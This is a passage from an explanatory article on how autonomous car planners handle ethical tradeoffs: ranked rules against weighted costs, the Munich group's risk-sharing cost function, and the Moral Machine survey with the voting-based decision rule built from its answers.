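A ranking is better suited to public debate than a set of weights. People can argue about whether a car should cross a line to give a cyclist more room, but few could say whether a weight should be 14 or 16. The public would also have to discuss how to measure violations of each rule, because whether a collision rule measures impact speed, injuries or fault can change the car's choice as much as the order of the rules.

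### Ranking compared with summing

If collision risk ranks above comfort, the planner never accepts more danger to a pedestrian for a smoother ride. But it also refuses trades that almost everyone would accept, as in this invented case:

| Candidate | Chance of injuring the cyclist | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 1.000 in a million | 120 |
| Overtake with a wide gap | 1.001 in a million | 2 |

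A lexicographic planner will make its passengers wait two minutes if that reduces a cyclist's risk by one in a billion. No prediction of traffic is that accurate, so the choice would depend on noise in the estimates. Two computed risks are also almost never exactly equal, so if the top rule is a continuous measure of risk, the planner may never reach the rules about traffic law, progress and comfort.

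A very large weight does not reproduce a lexicographic order exactly, because comfort still outweighs a small enough risk. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues, 2024) notes that no formula that gives each outcome a single real number can represent a lexicographic order over two continuous quantities. The economist Gérard Debreu showed this in 1954. For each level of risk, the scores for different amounts of comfort would have to occupy a separate interval. Each interval would contain a different fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. That is impossible, because fractions can be numbered one by one and a continuous scale has too many points for that.

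For a finite list of candidate trajectories, a weighted sum can always produce the same choice as ranked rules if the higher-ranked rule has a large enough weight. The weight needed depends on the list, so a weight that works in one scene may fail in the next.

### Thresholds and groups

One remedy is to ignore risk below a set level. Wongpiromsarn replaces each rule's violation with the amount by which its risk exceeds a threshold $\gamma$:

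$$r_{risk} = \max(\text{risk} - \gamma,\; 0)$$

All trajectories below the threshold tie, so the planner can move on to the next rule. In Wongpiromsarn's example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s towards pedestrians walking on the pavement 25 m ahead.

| Trajectory | Chance of a collision | Impact speed (m/s) | Other drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 15 | None |
| Slow down gently | 1% | 13.2 | Slows traffic slightly |
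| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | Blocks traffic, uncomfortable |
| Hold speed and move over | 0 | – | 1 m out of position in the lane |

In one example, a car approaches a group of people on a pavement. Slowing down makes a collision ten times as likely because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. The rules rank avoiding collisions first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort in either order. Without thresholds, the car brakes to a stop, as it would for every group of people on a pavement. If the designer tolerates a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, the car holds its speed. With a stricter limit on collisions and a lane-keeping threshold of at least 1 m, it moves over.

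The best trajectory also depends on how risk is measured. If the designer considers only the worst case, tolerates impacts at up to 14 m/s and keeps the lane rule strict, the best choice is to slow down gently, even though that trajectory is the most likely to hit someone. Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best under every measure and threshold. The probabilities are illustrative, but a real car that accepted a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting someone at every such group would do so about once in a thousand groups.

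A threshold brings back some of the tradeoffs the ranking was meant to prevent. As long as the danger to a cyclist stays below the threshold, the planner will increase it for any gain in comfort. The designer now has to decide how much danger to allow for the sake of comfort, but that is easier to debate than a weight.

Another remedy is to rank groups of rules and allow tradeoffs within each group. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes a weighted sum as a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank, and a lexicographic order as one with a total ranking. Ranked groups fall between the two. In *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving systems, the designer sets priorities between groups and can change them with the context, so that progress might rank above the rules of the road for an ambulance on duty. An algorithm can also swap groups to make the rulebook better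 match people's preferences between trajectories. Grouping reduces the number of strict priorities, but a tiny gain in the top group still outweighs any loss in the groups below unless the top group has a threshold.

### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) compare cost functions to consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, and constraints to deontology, which holds that some duties apply whatever the results. A dilemma is then an optimisation problem with no solution that satisfies every constraint.

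Their answer is a hybrid. Engineers can write each duty as a soft constraint, which the planner may break only at a very high cost. The car respects all its duties when it can, and when they conflict, the costs determine which one gives way. Gerdes and Thornton propose three, in order of priority:

1. Do not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. Do not collide with another vehicle, unless that is necessary to obey the first rule.
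3. Do not collide with anything else, unless that is necessary to obey the first two.

To follow these rules, a car needs only to recognise types of object. It does not have to estimate injuries, which would require information its sensors may not provide. But a car that followed the rules strictly would crash into an occupied car at high speed rather than gently bump a cyclist. Gerdes and Thornton accept that the outcome will sometimes be worse than a full calculation of harm would produce, in return for a clear respect for human life.

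One proposal is to treat traffic laws as costs, because people do. Drivers cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked van, for example, and few people object. In a simulation with an obstacle blocking the lane, a car with hard constraints on the lane boundaries stopped and became part of the blockage. With soft constraints, it could pass in the next lane or on the shoulder, depending on the costs.

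### Planners that use ranked rules

Censi and colleagues left open how to search for the best trajectory efficiently. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, at Boston University and the self-driving company Motional, developed a method for this in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021). The planner first tries to satisfy every rule. If that fails, it relaxes the lowest-priority group of rules and tries again, working upwards through the groups and their combinations if needed.

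In one of the researchers' simulations, the car came up behind a parked vehicle with pedestrians nearby. The planner relaxed only the lowest-ranked rule, minimum speed, and stopped the car behind the parked vehicle. This was optimal under the ranking, but the researchers thought it might not be desirable. They in effect overruled their own priorities by relaxing lane keeping and comfort too, and the car drove round the parked vehicle.

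Xiao and colleagues also used the ranking to pass or fail trajectories after the fact. One hand-drawn trajectory broke the rule on clearance from moving vehicles by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lane-keeping rule by 0.025. It failed because the planner found an alternative that kept the required clearance, even though that alternative broke the lane-keeping rule by 0.028 and the minimum-speed rule by 0.742. They acknowledge that failing a trajectory whenever a slightly better one exists could produce too many failures, and they suggest a "provisional pass" for further investigation.

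Other researchers have built priorities into model predictive control, an optimisation method that constantly replans. *Prioritized Obstacle Avoidance in Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Rasekhipour, 2017) separates obstacles that a car can drive over from those it must avoid, and ranks the second kind by the cost of a crash. The planner ran in real time on a test vehicle. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes a related framework that ranks road users and reduces their collision risk in that order. If applied strictly, this ranking would let a negligible benefit to the person at the top outweigh a serious danger to everyone else.

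Ranked rules are also hard to optimise. The usual method finds the best result for the top rule, fixes it and moves down, so it can settle on a poor solution before reaching the lower rules. Penlington and colleagues instead keep all the rules in one weighted sum and gradually shrink the lower weights. They compared the methods in 15 variants of a simulated scene in which another vehicle cuts in and brakes to join a traffic jam. The car stayed behind that vehicle in every variant under the usual method, but changed lane in 14 under theirs. Their method gave the better result in 13 variants, counting differences of up to 0.001 on a rule as ties. However, its average violation of the collision rule was higher (0.0038 against 0.00006), so ranking the methods by their averages would favour the usual one.

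Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the lorry maker Daimler Truck, gave up strict ranking in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Their research planner sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. It squares the violations and adds them up, weighting higher tiers up to 100 million times as heavily as lower ones. They describe this as a bias towards higher priorities, since a large enough gain in a low tier can still outweigh a violation in a high one. Because violations are squared, a safety violation of 0.0001 adds no more to the total than an efficiency violation of 1. Tiny safety gains therefore don't override everything else, which is similar to the effect of a threshold.

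The planner typically takes 28 milliseconds to find a trajectory and records how far it relaxes each rule, so engineers can check its choices afterwards. In 150 simulated scenes based on Waymo's recordings, it relaxed its collision-distance rule in 2.5 per cent of time steps and its route rule in about 17 per cent. Its average compliance across 16 safety and traffic rules was about the same as that of the recorded human drivers, but it did 2.3 percentage points worse on speed limits and 2.1 points worse on staying on the drivable surface. The planner had no separate term for 12 of the 25 rules in the evaluation, including stopping at stop signs and yielding at crosswalks.

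## Cost functions that share risk between road users

Even a top-ranked rule against collisions leaves open how a car should divide the remaining risk among the people around it. When a car passes between a cyclist and a truck, giving one more room leaves less for the other. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2022 preprint later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, describes a planner that calculates the risk to each road user separately and includes how that risk is shared in its cost function. Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp of the Technical University of Munich designed the planner for ordinary driving as well as emergencies.

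### From trajectories to risks

The planner first samples many trajectories from the car's current position. For each one, it calculates the probability of hitting each nearby road user at every moment. A neural network predicts where these road users will go, representing their possible positions as a bell curve around a most likely path. The probabilities account only for errors in these predictions, not errors in sensing or steering.

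The planner then estimates how much harm each collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The estimate depends mainly on how abruptly the crash would change a road user's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the formula is

$$\Delta v_A = u \times \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad u = \sqrt{v_B^2 - 2 v_B v_A \cos\alpha + v_A^2}$$

where *u* is the speed of one road user relative to the other, *m* is mass, *v* is each one's own speed and *α* is the angle between their directions of travel. Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 10 m/s runs into the back of a cyclist at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle weigh 90 kg together. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s. In a head-on collision at the same speeds, the changes are 14.2 and 0.8 m/s.

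The harm is then

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{area}}}$$

which rises along an S-shaped curve as Δ*v* grows. The term $c_{area}$ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the coefficients to a crash database kept by the US road safety agency, NHTSA, with one model for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists. The result corresponds to the probability of a serious injury or worse.

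They deliberately left out age, gender, quality of life and property damage. They also declined to judge whether death is worse than an injury that limits someone for life, so a crash certain to cause a serious but survivable injury gets the same score as one certain to kill.

The planner multiplies probability by harm to get a risk for each moment, then keeps only the highest value for each road user. It cannot simply add the values, because they mostly describe the same possible collision. A car that stays close beside a cyclist for five seconds therefore gets the same risk score as one that passes at the same distance in one second, if the peak risk is the same. Suryana and colleagues' averages had the opposite weakness, because they diluted the risk of a brief close pass.

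### The maximum acceptable risk

In its second step, the planner sorts the trajectories into four levels of validity and considers only the best level that contains any. One criterion is a maximum acceptable risk, $R_{max}$. The planner may choose a trajectory above this limit only if it has no alternative below it. In one of the Munich group's examples, overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed the limit, so the car stays behind them.

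For its own car, the planner combines the risks from different collisions by treating them as independent:

$$R = 1 - \prod_i (1 - R_i)$$

Risks of 0.01 from a truck and 0.02 from a van, for example, make a combined risk of 0.0298.

A planner that uses Wongpiromsarn's thresholds ignores any risk below them. The Munich planner still counts risks below $R_{max}$, because the total cost of a valid trajectory is the sum of its costs for risk, mobility and comfort. If no valid trajectory exists, the planner minimises the risk cost alone. A very low $R_{max}$ would therefore probably make the car useless in dense traffic, because the planner would hardly ever take mobility into account.

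Geisslinger and colleagues do not propose a value. They suggest the current safety of human drivers as a first indication, but expect the public to demand that machines be considerably safer. A follow-up from the same group, *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), proposes weighing risks against benefits, as regulators do when they approve medicines. The comparison is imperfect because a patient bears the risk of a medicine and also benefits from it, while a cyclist bears the risk of being overtaken without any benefit.

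### Four ways to count risk

The third step is to calculate the cost, and in the fourth the car starts to carry out the cheapest trajectory before planning again. The risk part of the cost is

$$J_{risk} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

The preprint misprints the last term as a second $J_B$, but the accompanying text makes clear that it should be $J_R$, the responsibility term.

The first term is the average risk across all *n* road users, including the car:

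$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$$

The Bayes principle, as Geisslinger and colleagues call it, is to minimise the average risk across road users. For a given group of road users, this also minimises the total risk, regardless of who bears it.

The equality term is the average difference in risk between two road users, taken over every pair:

$$J_E = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|}{n(n-1)/2}$$

It is zero when everyone faces the same risk, even if that risk is high.

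The third term is for the person who could come off worst:

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma}$$

This term uses harm instead of risk, so an unlikely collision counts as much as a likely one. The exponent *γ* is at least 1, and increasing it shrinks the term because harm never exceeds 1. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not individual manoeuvres.

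The responsibility term reduces the weight of people who helped to create the danger:

$$J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

Here $r_i$ is 0 for someone with no responsibility and always stays below 1, so the planner never disregards anyone completely. As printed, though, the formula can go badly wrong. With three road users, the average counts only a third of each person's risk, so an $r_i$ of 0.5 would subtract more than the average had added, and the planner would gain by endangering that person. Geisslinger and colleagues rule this out in their text, where an $r_i$ of 1 would exactly cancel the person's share of the average. Dividing $J_R$ by *n* gives the result they describe:

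$$J_B - J_R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (1 - r_i) R_i$$

### A choice between two trajectories

Suppose a car passing between a cyclist and a truck has two options, with invented risks and nobody at fault:

| Trajectory | Car | Cyclist | Truck | Average risk | Average difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0 | **0.0033** | 0.0060 | 0.0093 |
| Second | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.0040 | 0.0033 | **0.0073** |

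A planner that minimises average risk chooses the first trajectory, which leaves nearly all the danger with the cyclist. If an equality term is added with the same weight as average risk, the planner chooses the second. This raises total risk by a fifth but cuts the cyclist's risk by a third, and most of the increase goes to the car. The planner switches to the second trajectory once the equality term's weight exceeds a quarter of the weight on average risk.

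Adding the worst-off term can easily reverse this. Suppose the greatest possible harm to anyone is 0.5 on the first trajectory and 0.6 on the second, perhaps because the car would be slightly faster. With *γ* at 1 and all weights equal, the 0.1 difference is fifty times the gap between the two sums. Even with *γ* at 10, the term adds about 0.001 to the first and 0.006 to the second, so the first still has the lower cost. Harms are usually far larger numbers than risks, so equal weights do not give the principles equal influence.

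Averaging also gives one person's risk less weight in a crowd. If only the car and the cyclist are present and only the cyclist is at risk, a risk of 0.009 adds 0.0045 to the average. With 18 more people nearby who are in no danger, it adds 0.00045. The equality term also shrinks tenfold, while the delay and discomfort terms stay the same. On a busy street, the planner would therefore accept more danger to the cyclist to save the same amount of time, unless the worst-off term or $R_{max}$ prevents it. Geisslinger and colleagues average so that the number of road users does not change the size of the terms, but a plain sum would avoid this particular problem.

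### The test on 2,000 scenarios

The Munich group compared three versions of the planner in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of simulated traffic scenes. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and the researchers had written others to be dangerous. The ethical version weighted its principles equally, the selfish version minimised the risk to its own car, and the standard version ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero under all three, so the researchers compared the 100 highest values for each group of road users.

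The ethical and selfish versions both considered risk, and both reduced it for everyone. The car's own risk was similar under the two, but the ethical version put other road users at much less risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues describe this as moving risk from vulnerable road users to the car, and say those road users benefit more than the car loses. Vulnerable road users still faced the highest risks, because a collision hurts them more.

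In the simulated crashes, however, total harm to vulnerable road users was similar under the ethical and selfish versions. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The planner itself calculated the risks it was trying to minimise, so lower risk values partly show that the optimiser works. Harm in crashes is a more independent measure, and on that measure the benefit to pedestrians and cyclists is unproven.

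The researchers did not test the responsibility term, the most contentious part of the formula. They left it out because the simulated road users follow fixed movements and do not react to the car.

In *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, Wei and Wang (2023) reran the Munich planner on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, alongside a version with better predictions and an extra term for total risk.

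| | Scenarios completed | Total harm | Harm to the car's occupants | Harm to all others | Of which vulnerable road users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich planner | 70.70% | 22.35 | 11.50 | 10.84 | 3.11 |
| Modified planner | 77.95% | 18.16 | 9.86 | 8.30 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19 per cent, while harm to vulnerable road users rose by 11 per cent. Wei and Wang suggest that the weight on their new term may be too high. But that increase was 0.34, about a third of the harm from one crash of maximum severity, so a single collision could explain it. The original planner, which is research software, also failed to complete nearly three scenarios in ten.

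TUMFTM's public *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* software includes settings for all three versions. Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat the full test in about two days.

### Risk as other drivers see it

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that planners like the Munich one miss the danger of moves that other drivers can't anticipate, because they estimate every risk from the self-driving car's point of view. For example, if the car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and cuts in ahead, its sensors may show plenty of room, but the other driver has had no chance to anticipate the move.

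They also write that the Munich planner does not account for differences in how severe a collision is for each side. That seems wrong, since its harm formula gives the cyclist in the earlier example a far larger change in speed than the car. The criticism is fair about uncertainty, because a driver who has not seen the car cannot predict its movements well, even if the car predicts the driver's well.

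Their own planner estimates two risks for each pair. The first depends on the car's uncertainty about the other vehicle, and the second depends on that vehicle's uncertainty about the car. An egoistic planner minimises the first risk, an altruistic planner minimises the second, and a collective planner minimises their average.

The 683 scenarios comprised 547 at T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 highway scenes recorded in the United States. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran each scenario seven times: once with the egoistic planner, and three times with each of the other two, once each for drivers assumed to be good, moderate or poor at predicting the car. In one merge, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict it well. When they could not, it slowed down and joined behind the second vehicle, where there was more space.

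The altruistic planner produced the highest combined risk, because it put its own car in considerable danger without making others much safer than the collective planner did. The collective planner matched or beat the egoistic one on combined risk. It also made nearly as much progress:

| Average distance travelled (m) | Egoistic | Collective | Altruistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-junctions | 52.3 | 51.7–52.0 | 46.4–51.2 |
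| Merges | 92.6 | 91.6–94.2 | 91.0–99.7 |
| Highway | 109.0 | 108.2–109.5 | 101.4–110.0 |

Considering others therefore delayed the passengers very little. But four-fifths of the scenarios were T-junctions, and none of the three sets was built around pedestrians or cyclists, for whom risk sharing matters most. A planner on the road would also need a model of what other people can see and expect, and Tolksdorf and colleagues say such models are still at an early stage.

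### Training a model to share risk

Designers can also build the Munich terms into a learned driving model. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Dianzhao Li and Ostap Okhrin of TU Dresden used the average, equality and worst-off terms, but not the responsibility term. They kept these separate from the reward for progress and smooth driving. The designer sets a limit on the expected total risk cost, and training adjusts the weight on risk to keep the model within that limit. The designer doesn't have to choose that weight by hand, but still has to choose the limit and the weights of the three terms within the risk cost.

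Li and Okhrin trained their models on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's public recordings and tested them on 75 others. With the strictest limit, the average risks were:

| Model | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Full method, own risk only | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Without the memory component, everyone's risk | 0.046 | 0.213 |
| Without the memory component, own risk only | 0.044 | 0.158 |
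| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |

The clearest finding is that driving was much safer with any kind of risk cost than with none. The full method also made the car itself safer when it considered everyone, which Li and Okhrin take as evidence that cooperative driving benefits the car too. The other results make that hard to accept as a general rule. With the loosest limit, the full method's selfish version had the lower risk to its own car, at 0.025 against 0.031. Without the component that remembers earlier moments, the model trained on everyone's risk was more dangerous to others than the selfish one. The results also varied widely between scenarios.

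In one scenario, the car came up behind a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic. The full method's ethical version stayed behind the cyclist, while the model with no risk cost tried to overtake with very little room. None of the three terms gives cyclists special protection. However, the risk calculation during training used the real future paths of pedestrians and cyclists with some noise added, which is better information than a car on the road would have.

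### Equality by making someone worse off

According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) argue in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* that the Munich planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. Average risk and equality already conflict in the example with the cyclist and truck. A designer could reply that a weighted sum is meant to compromise between conflicting principles. But one of the principles can also favor an option that helps nobody.

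Suppose the car's only alternative to the first trajectory exposes the car, the cyclist and the truck to a risk of 0.009 each. The cyclist is no safer than before, and the other two are in much more danger. But the average difference falls to zero, so the sum of the two terms is 0.0090, slightly less than the first trajectory's 0.0093. If the two terms have equal weights, the planner therefore chooses the alternative.

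Keeping the equality weight below half the weight on average risk prevents this. Raising one person's risk by a small amount *δ* adds *δ/n* to the average. It narrows at most *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairwise differences, so the equality term falls by at most 2*δ/n*. With an equality weight below a half, the increase therefore always raises the total cost. In the earlier example, a quarter was enough to protect the cyclist, so a weight between a quarter and a half would do so without ever favoring a pointless increase in risk. The equal weights in the 2,000-scenario test were outside this range. A responsibility discount lowers the upper limit because it reduces how much a person's risk adds to the average.

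### Discounts for people at fault

The Munich planner assigns responsibility on three grounds. First, a road user may be responsible for a possible collision if they break traffic rules. To check this, the planner works out the area each road user could physically and legally reach, and whether the collision lies outside it. Second, heavy vehicles get a small share of responsibility simply for the danger they bring to the road. Third, a driver who had room to avoid a crash is more responsible than one who did not, as when one car runs into the back of another.

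The discount is partly meant to deter pedestrians from deliberately stepping out in front of self-driving cars, which some may do if they learn that the cars always stop. But a child who chases a ball into the road is not exploiting the car and probably does not know about the discount.

Suppose the car can brake in its lane, with a risk of 0.001 to itself and 0.010 to the child, or swerve towards a wall, with risks of 0.005 and 0.004. Swerving has the lower average risk (0.0045 against 0.0055). If the planner sets the child's responsibility at 0.5, it counts only half of the child's risk, and the averages become 0.0035 for swerving and 0.0030 for braking. Because of this discount, the car brakes in its lane, which makes the child two and a half times as likely to suffer serious harm as if it had swerved.

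The other terms offer some protection, because the discount applies only to average risk. The equality term still counts the child's full risk, and in this example giving it just over a sixteenth of the weight on average risk makes the car swerve again. This approach is less strict than the rule of Censi and colleagues, which treats every at-fault collision as worse than every blameless one, but its protection depends on weights that nobody has set.

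Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge that the car may be unable to distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for her life, and they accept that the planner will sometimes misjudge people. The planner would have to estimate age to exempt children, but the designers excluded age from the harm model. Exempting all pedestrians would be simpler and probably safer, but it would remove most of the deterrence.

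### Who should set the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and $R_{max}$ open. They want a social consensus among all road users and suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals may need different settings. A European Commission expert group has also called for shared ethical principles in managing risk. Individual settings seem hard to reconcile with shared principles. Geisslinger and colleagues warn that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them at all costs. Cyclists have no access to the settings of the cars around them.

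Surveys suggest people may be less selfish than this implies. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. The middle position gave the lowest chance of any collision. On average, participants moved the car away from the middle, towards the vehicle with fewer people inside, by about two of 99 steps for each extra passenger on the other side. They did much the same when told to imagine themselves in the self-driving car, although leaving the middle increased their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 participants, 92 per cent knew that the middle was safest for them.

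People in different countries may also agree more than the Munich group expects. In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority did not simply minimise the chance of an accident.

These answers cannot be turned directly into weights for the Munich formula, because it averages over road users and so counts a full minibus the same as a car with one occupant. The German survey also found only a slight and statistically uncertain preference for giving a cyclist more room than a car with one occupant. Participants were told that any collision would kill everyone involved, which removed the main reason to give cyclists extra space. To set the equality and worst-off weights, researchers would have to ask how much risk people in a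 car should accept to protect someone the same crash would hurt far more.

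## The Moral Machine experiment and decision rules built from votes

Krügel and Uhl asked people how a car should divide risk between road users. The Moral Machine, a much larger and more famous survey, used scenarios in which the outcomes were certain. The website opened in June 2016 and asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million of these decisions from 233 countries, dependencies and territories. Other researchers then turned the answers into a rule that a car could use to make such decisions.

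### What visitors saw

Each dilemma shows a car with failed brakes and two possible outcomes. The car can stay on course or swerve, and either way it kills one group of characters and spares the other. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The visitor clicks on the preferred outcome, and cannot choose to toss a coin or to treat both groups alike.

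Each group has one to five members, drawn from 20 characters that include a baby in a stroller, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. A session has 13 dilemmas. One is completely random, and the other 12 include two for each of six attributes: species, number, age, fitness, gender and social status. Every dilemma also randomly varies who dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Excluding the completely random dilemmas, there are about 26 million combinations, so a visitor is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

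Awad and colleagues estimated how much each of the nine attributes affected a group's chance of being spared, averaging over the others. The table lists the attributes from strongest effect to weakest.

| Attribute | Spared more often | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Strong |
| Number | More characters over fewer | Strong |
| Age | Younger over older | Strong (0.49) |
| Law | Legal crossing over illegal | Moderate |
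| Status | Executives over homeless people | Weaker but clear |
| Fitness | Athletic over large people | Weaker but clear |
| Gender | Women over men | Weaker but clear |
| Place | Pedestrians over passengers | Weak |
| Action | Staying on course over swerving | Weak (0.06) |

The 0.49 is a difference between two probabilities. Since one group always dies, the two probabilities add up to 1, so visitors spared the younger group about 74.5 per cent of the time and the older group 25.5 per cent. They favoured staying on course over swerving by only 53 to 47 per cent. When a character appeared alone, a girl's chance of being spared was 0.15 higher than an adult's. The baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman were the most likely to be spared, and the criminal was less likely to be spared than the dog.

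These effects depend partly on which dilemmas the website offered. In the age dilemmas, the younger group always faced an older one. Awad and colleagues point out in their supplement that adding an equal share of dilemmas between similar groups would roughly halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species, and increase those of law, place and action. The figure of 0.49 therefore describes how people answered this particular set of questions. It also doesn't measure how many elderly people visitors would sacrifice for one child.

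### Differences between countries

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their nine effects were. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories linked to France.

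The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern. The Southern cluster also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets, and strong preferences for sparing women and fit people. The preference for sparing pedestrians was about the same in all three clusters, as was the preference for sparing people who cross legally.

Some of the differences between countries correlate with known features of those countries. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. People in countries with more unequal incomes favoured the executive over the homeless person more strongly. The closer a country was to the United States in an established survey of cultural values, the more its answers resembled American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Across the whole sample, 492,921 respondents also answered questions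 about themselves, and splitting them by age, sex, income, education, politics or religion never reversed the direction of a preference.

The correlation with inequality complicates the case for programming national preferences into cars. If inequality makes respondents care less about homeless people, a car tuned to local opinion would reproduce that inequality in its choice of whom to hit.

### What the experiment's designers recommended

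Awad and colleagues describe the three strongest preferences as possible building blocks for machine ethics, or at least as topics that policymakers have to consider, but they do not propose that cars should obey the results. A German ethics commission had already rejected distinctions based on age. Awad and colleagues reply that a government that does the same will have to explain its decision, and should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children.

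Awad and colleagues' main argument for consulting the public is that people who dislike the principles in the software may refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road, and society would then lose any safety benefit. In the supplement, they add that they do not endorse valuing any humans above others and do not suggest that cars should discriminate on the grounds they tested. They end the accepted manuscript's discussion of the sample by hoping that governments will organise public consultations.

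### Turning votes into a rule

Some of the same researchers worked on *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017), which describes a system that takes a new dilemma and returns the outcome the website's visitors would, in a sense, have voted for. The team wanted the vote to decide only when every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law does not determine what to do.

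The researchers began with 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 voters, an average of 14 each. They described each outcome with 23 numbers. Twenty are the deaths for each type of character, and another is the total number of deaths. The last two record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians and whether they are crossing legally.

Next, they fitted a separate model to each voter. The model gives the voter a list of 23 weights, *β*, and scores an outcome *x* by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. People do not always answer consistently, so the model includes random noise. The probability that the voter prefers outcome *x* to outcome *z* is

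$$P(x \text{ preferred to } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Two outcomes with equal scores are chosen equally often, while a lead of 1 gives a probability of about 84 per cent. The fitted weights are those that make the voter's actual answers most probable.

A car in an emergency has no time to consult 1.3 million models. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore combined them in advance by averaging the weights:

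$$\bar{\beta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i$$

In a new dilemma, the system scores each available outcome with the average weights and picks the outcome with the highest score. The score is the negative of a weighted cost function like those in hand-built planners, except that the weights come from the public instead of an engineer.

Voting rules can produce different winners from the same ballots. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that once a single model of this kind represents society, every rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support will accept the outcome with the highest average score, so the choice among these rules does not matter. With two common rules, removing some of the losing options also leaves the winner unchanged. However, the proof applies to the averaged model, and averaging has already settled the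 disagreements between voters.

### An example with three voters

Suppose there are three voters and three features, with invented weights. A car can stay on course and kill two adults crossing on red, or swerve and kill one child crossing on green.

| Voter | Per death | Extra if a child | Extra if crossing on red | Score for staying | Score for swerving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −1.8 | −1.2 | Swerve |
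| B | −0.9 | −0.4 | 0 | −1.8 | −1.3 | Swerve |
| C | −0.8 | −3.0 | +0.5 | −0.6 | −3.8 | Stay |
| Average | −0.9 | −1.2 | +0.2 | −1.4 | −2.1 | Stay |

For voter A, staying scores 2 × (−1.0) + 2 × 0.1 = −1.8, and swerving scores −1.0 − 0.2 = −1.2. A and B would both rather lose one person than two. C cares so much about children that the averaged scores favor staying, as C does. The car therefore kills the two adults, although two of the three voters would have swerved.

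The average weights also imply tradeoffs that nobody voted for directly. An adult crossing on red counts for 0.7 and a child crossing on green for 2.1, so the car would sacrifice up to three such adults to save the child.

Whether C should prevail is debatable. Many people think a strong conviction should count for more than a mild one, and a simple majority vote ignores strength. But the weights measure how consistently a voter answers, not conviction in the ordinary sense. Because the model has a fixed amount of noise, a voter who answers very consistently gets large weights, and one who hesitates or clicks carelessly gets small ones. Someone who follows a single crude rule without exception may therefore have more influence than someone who weighs each case.

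### What the accuracy figures measure

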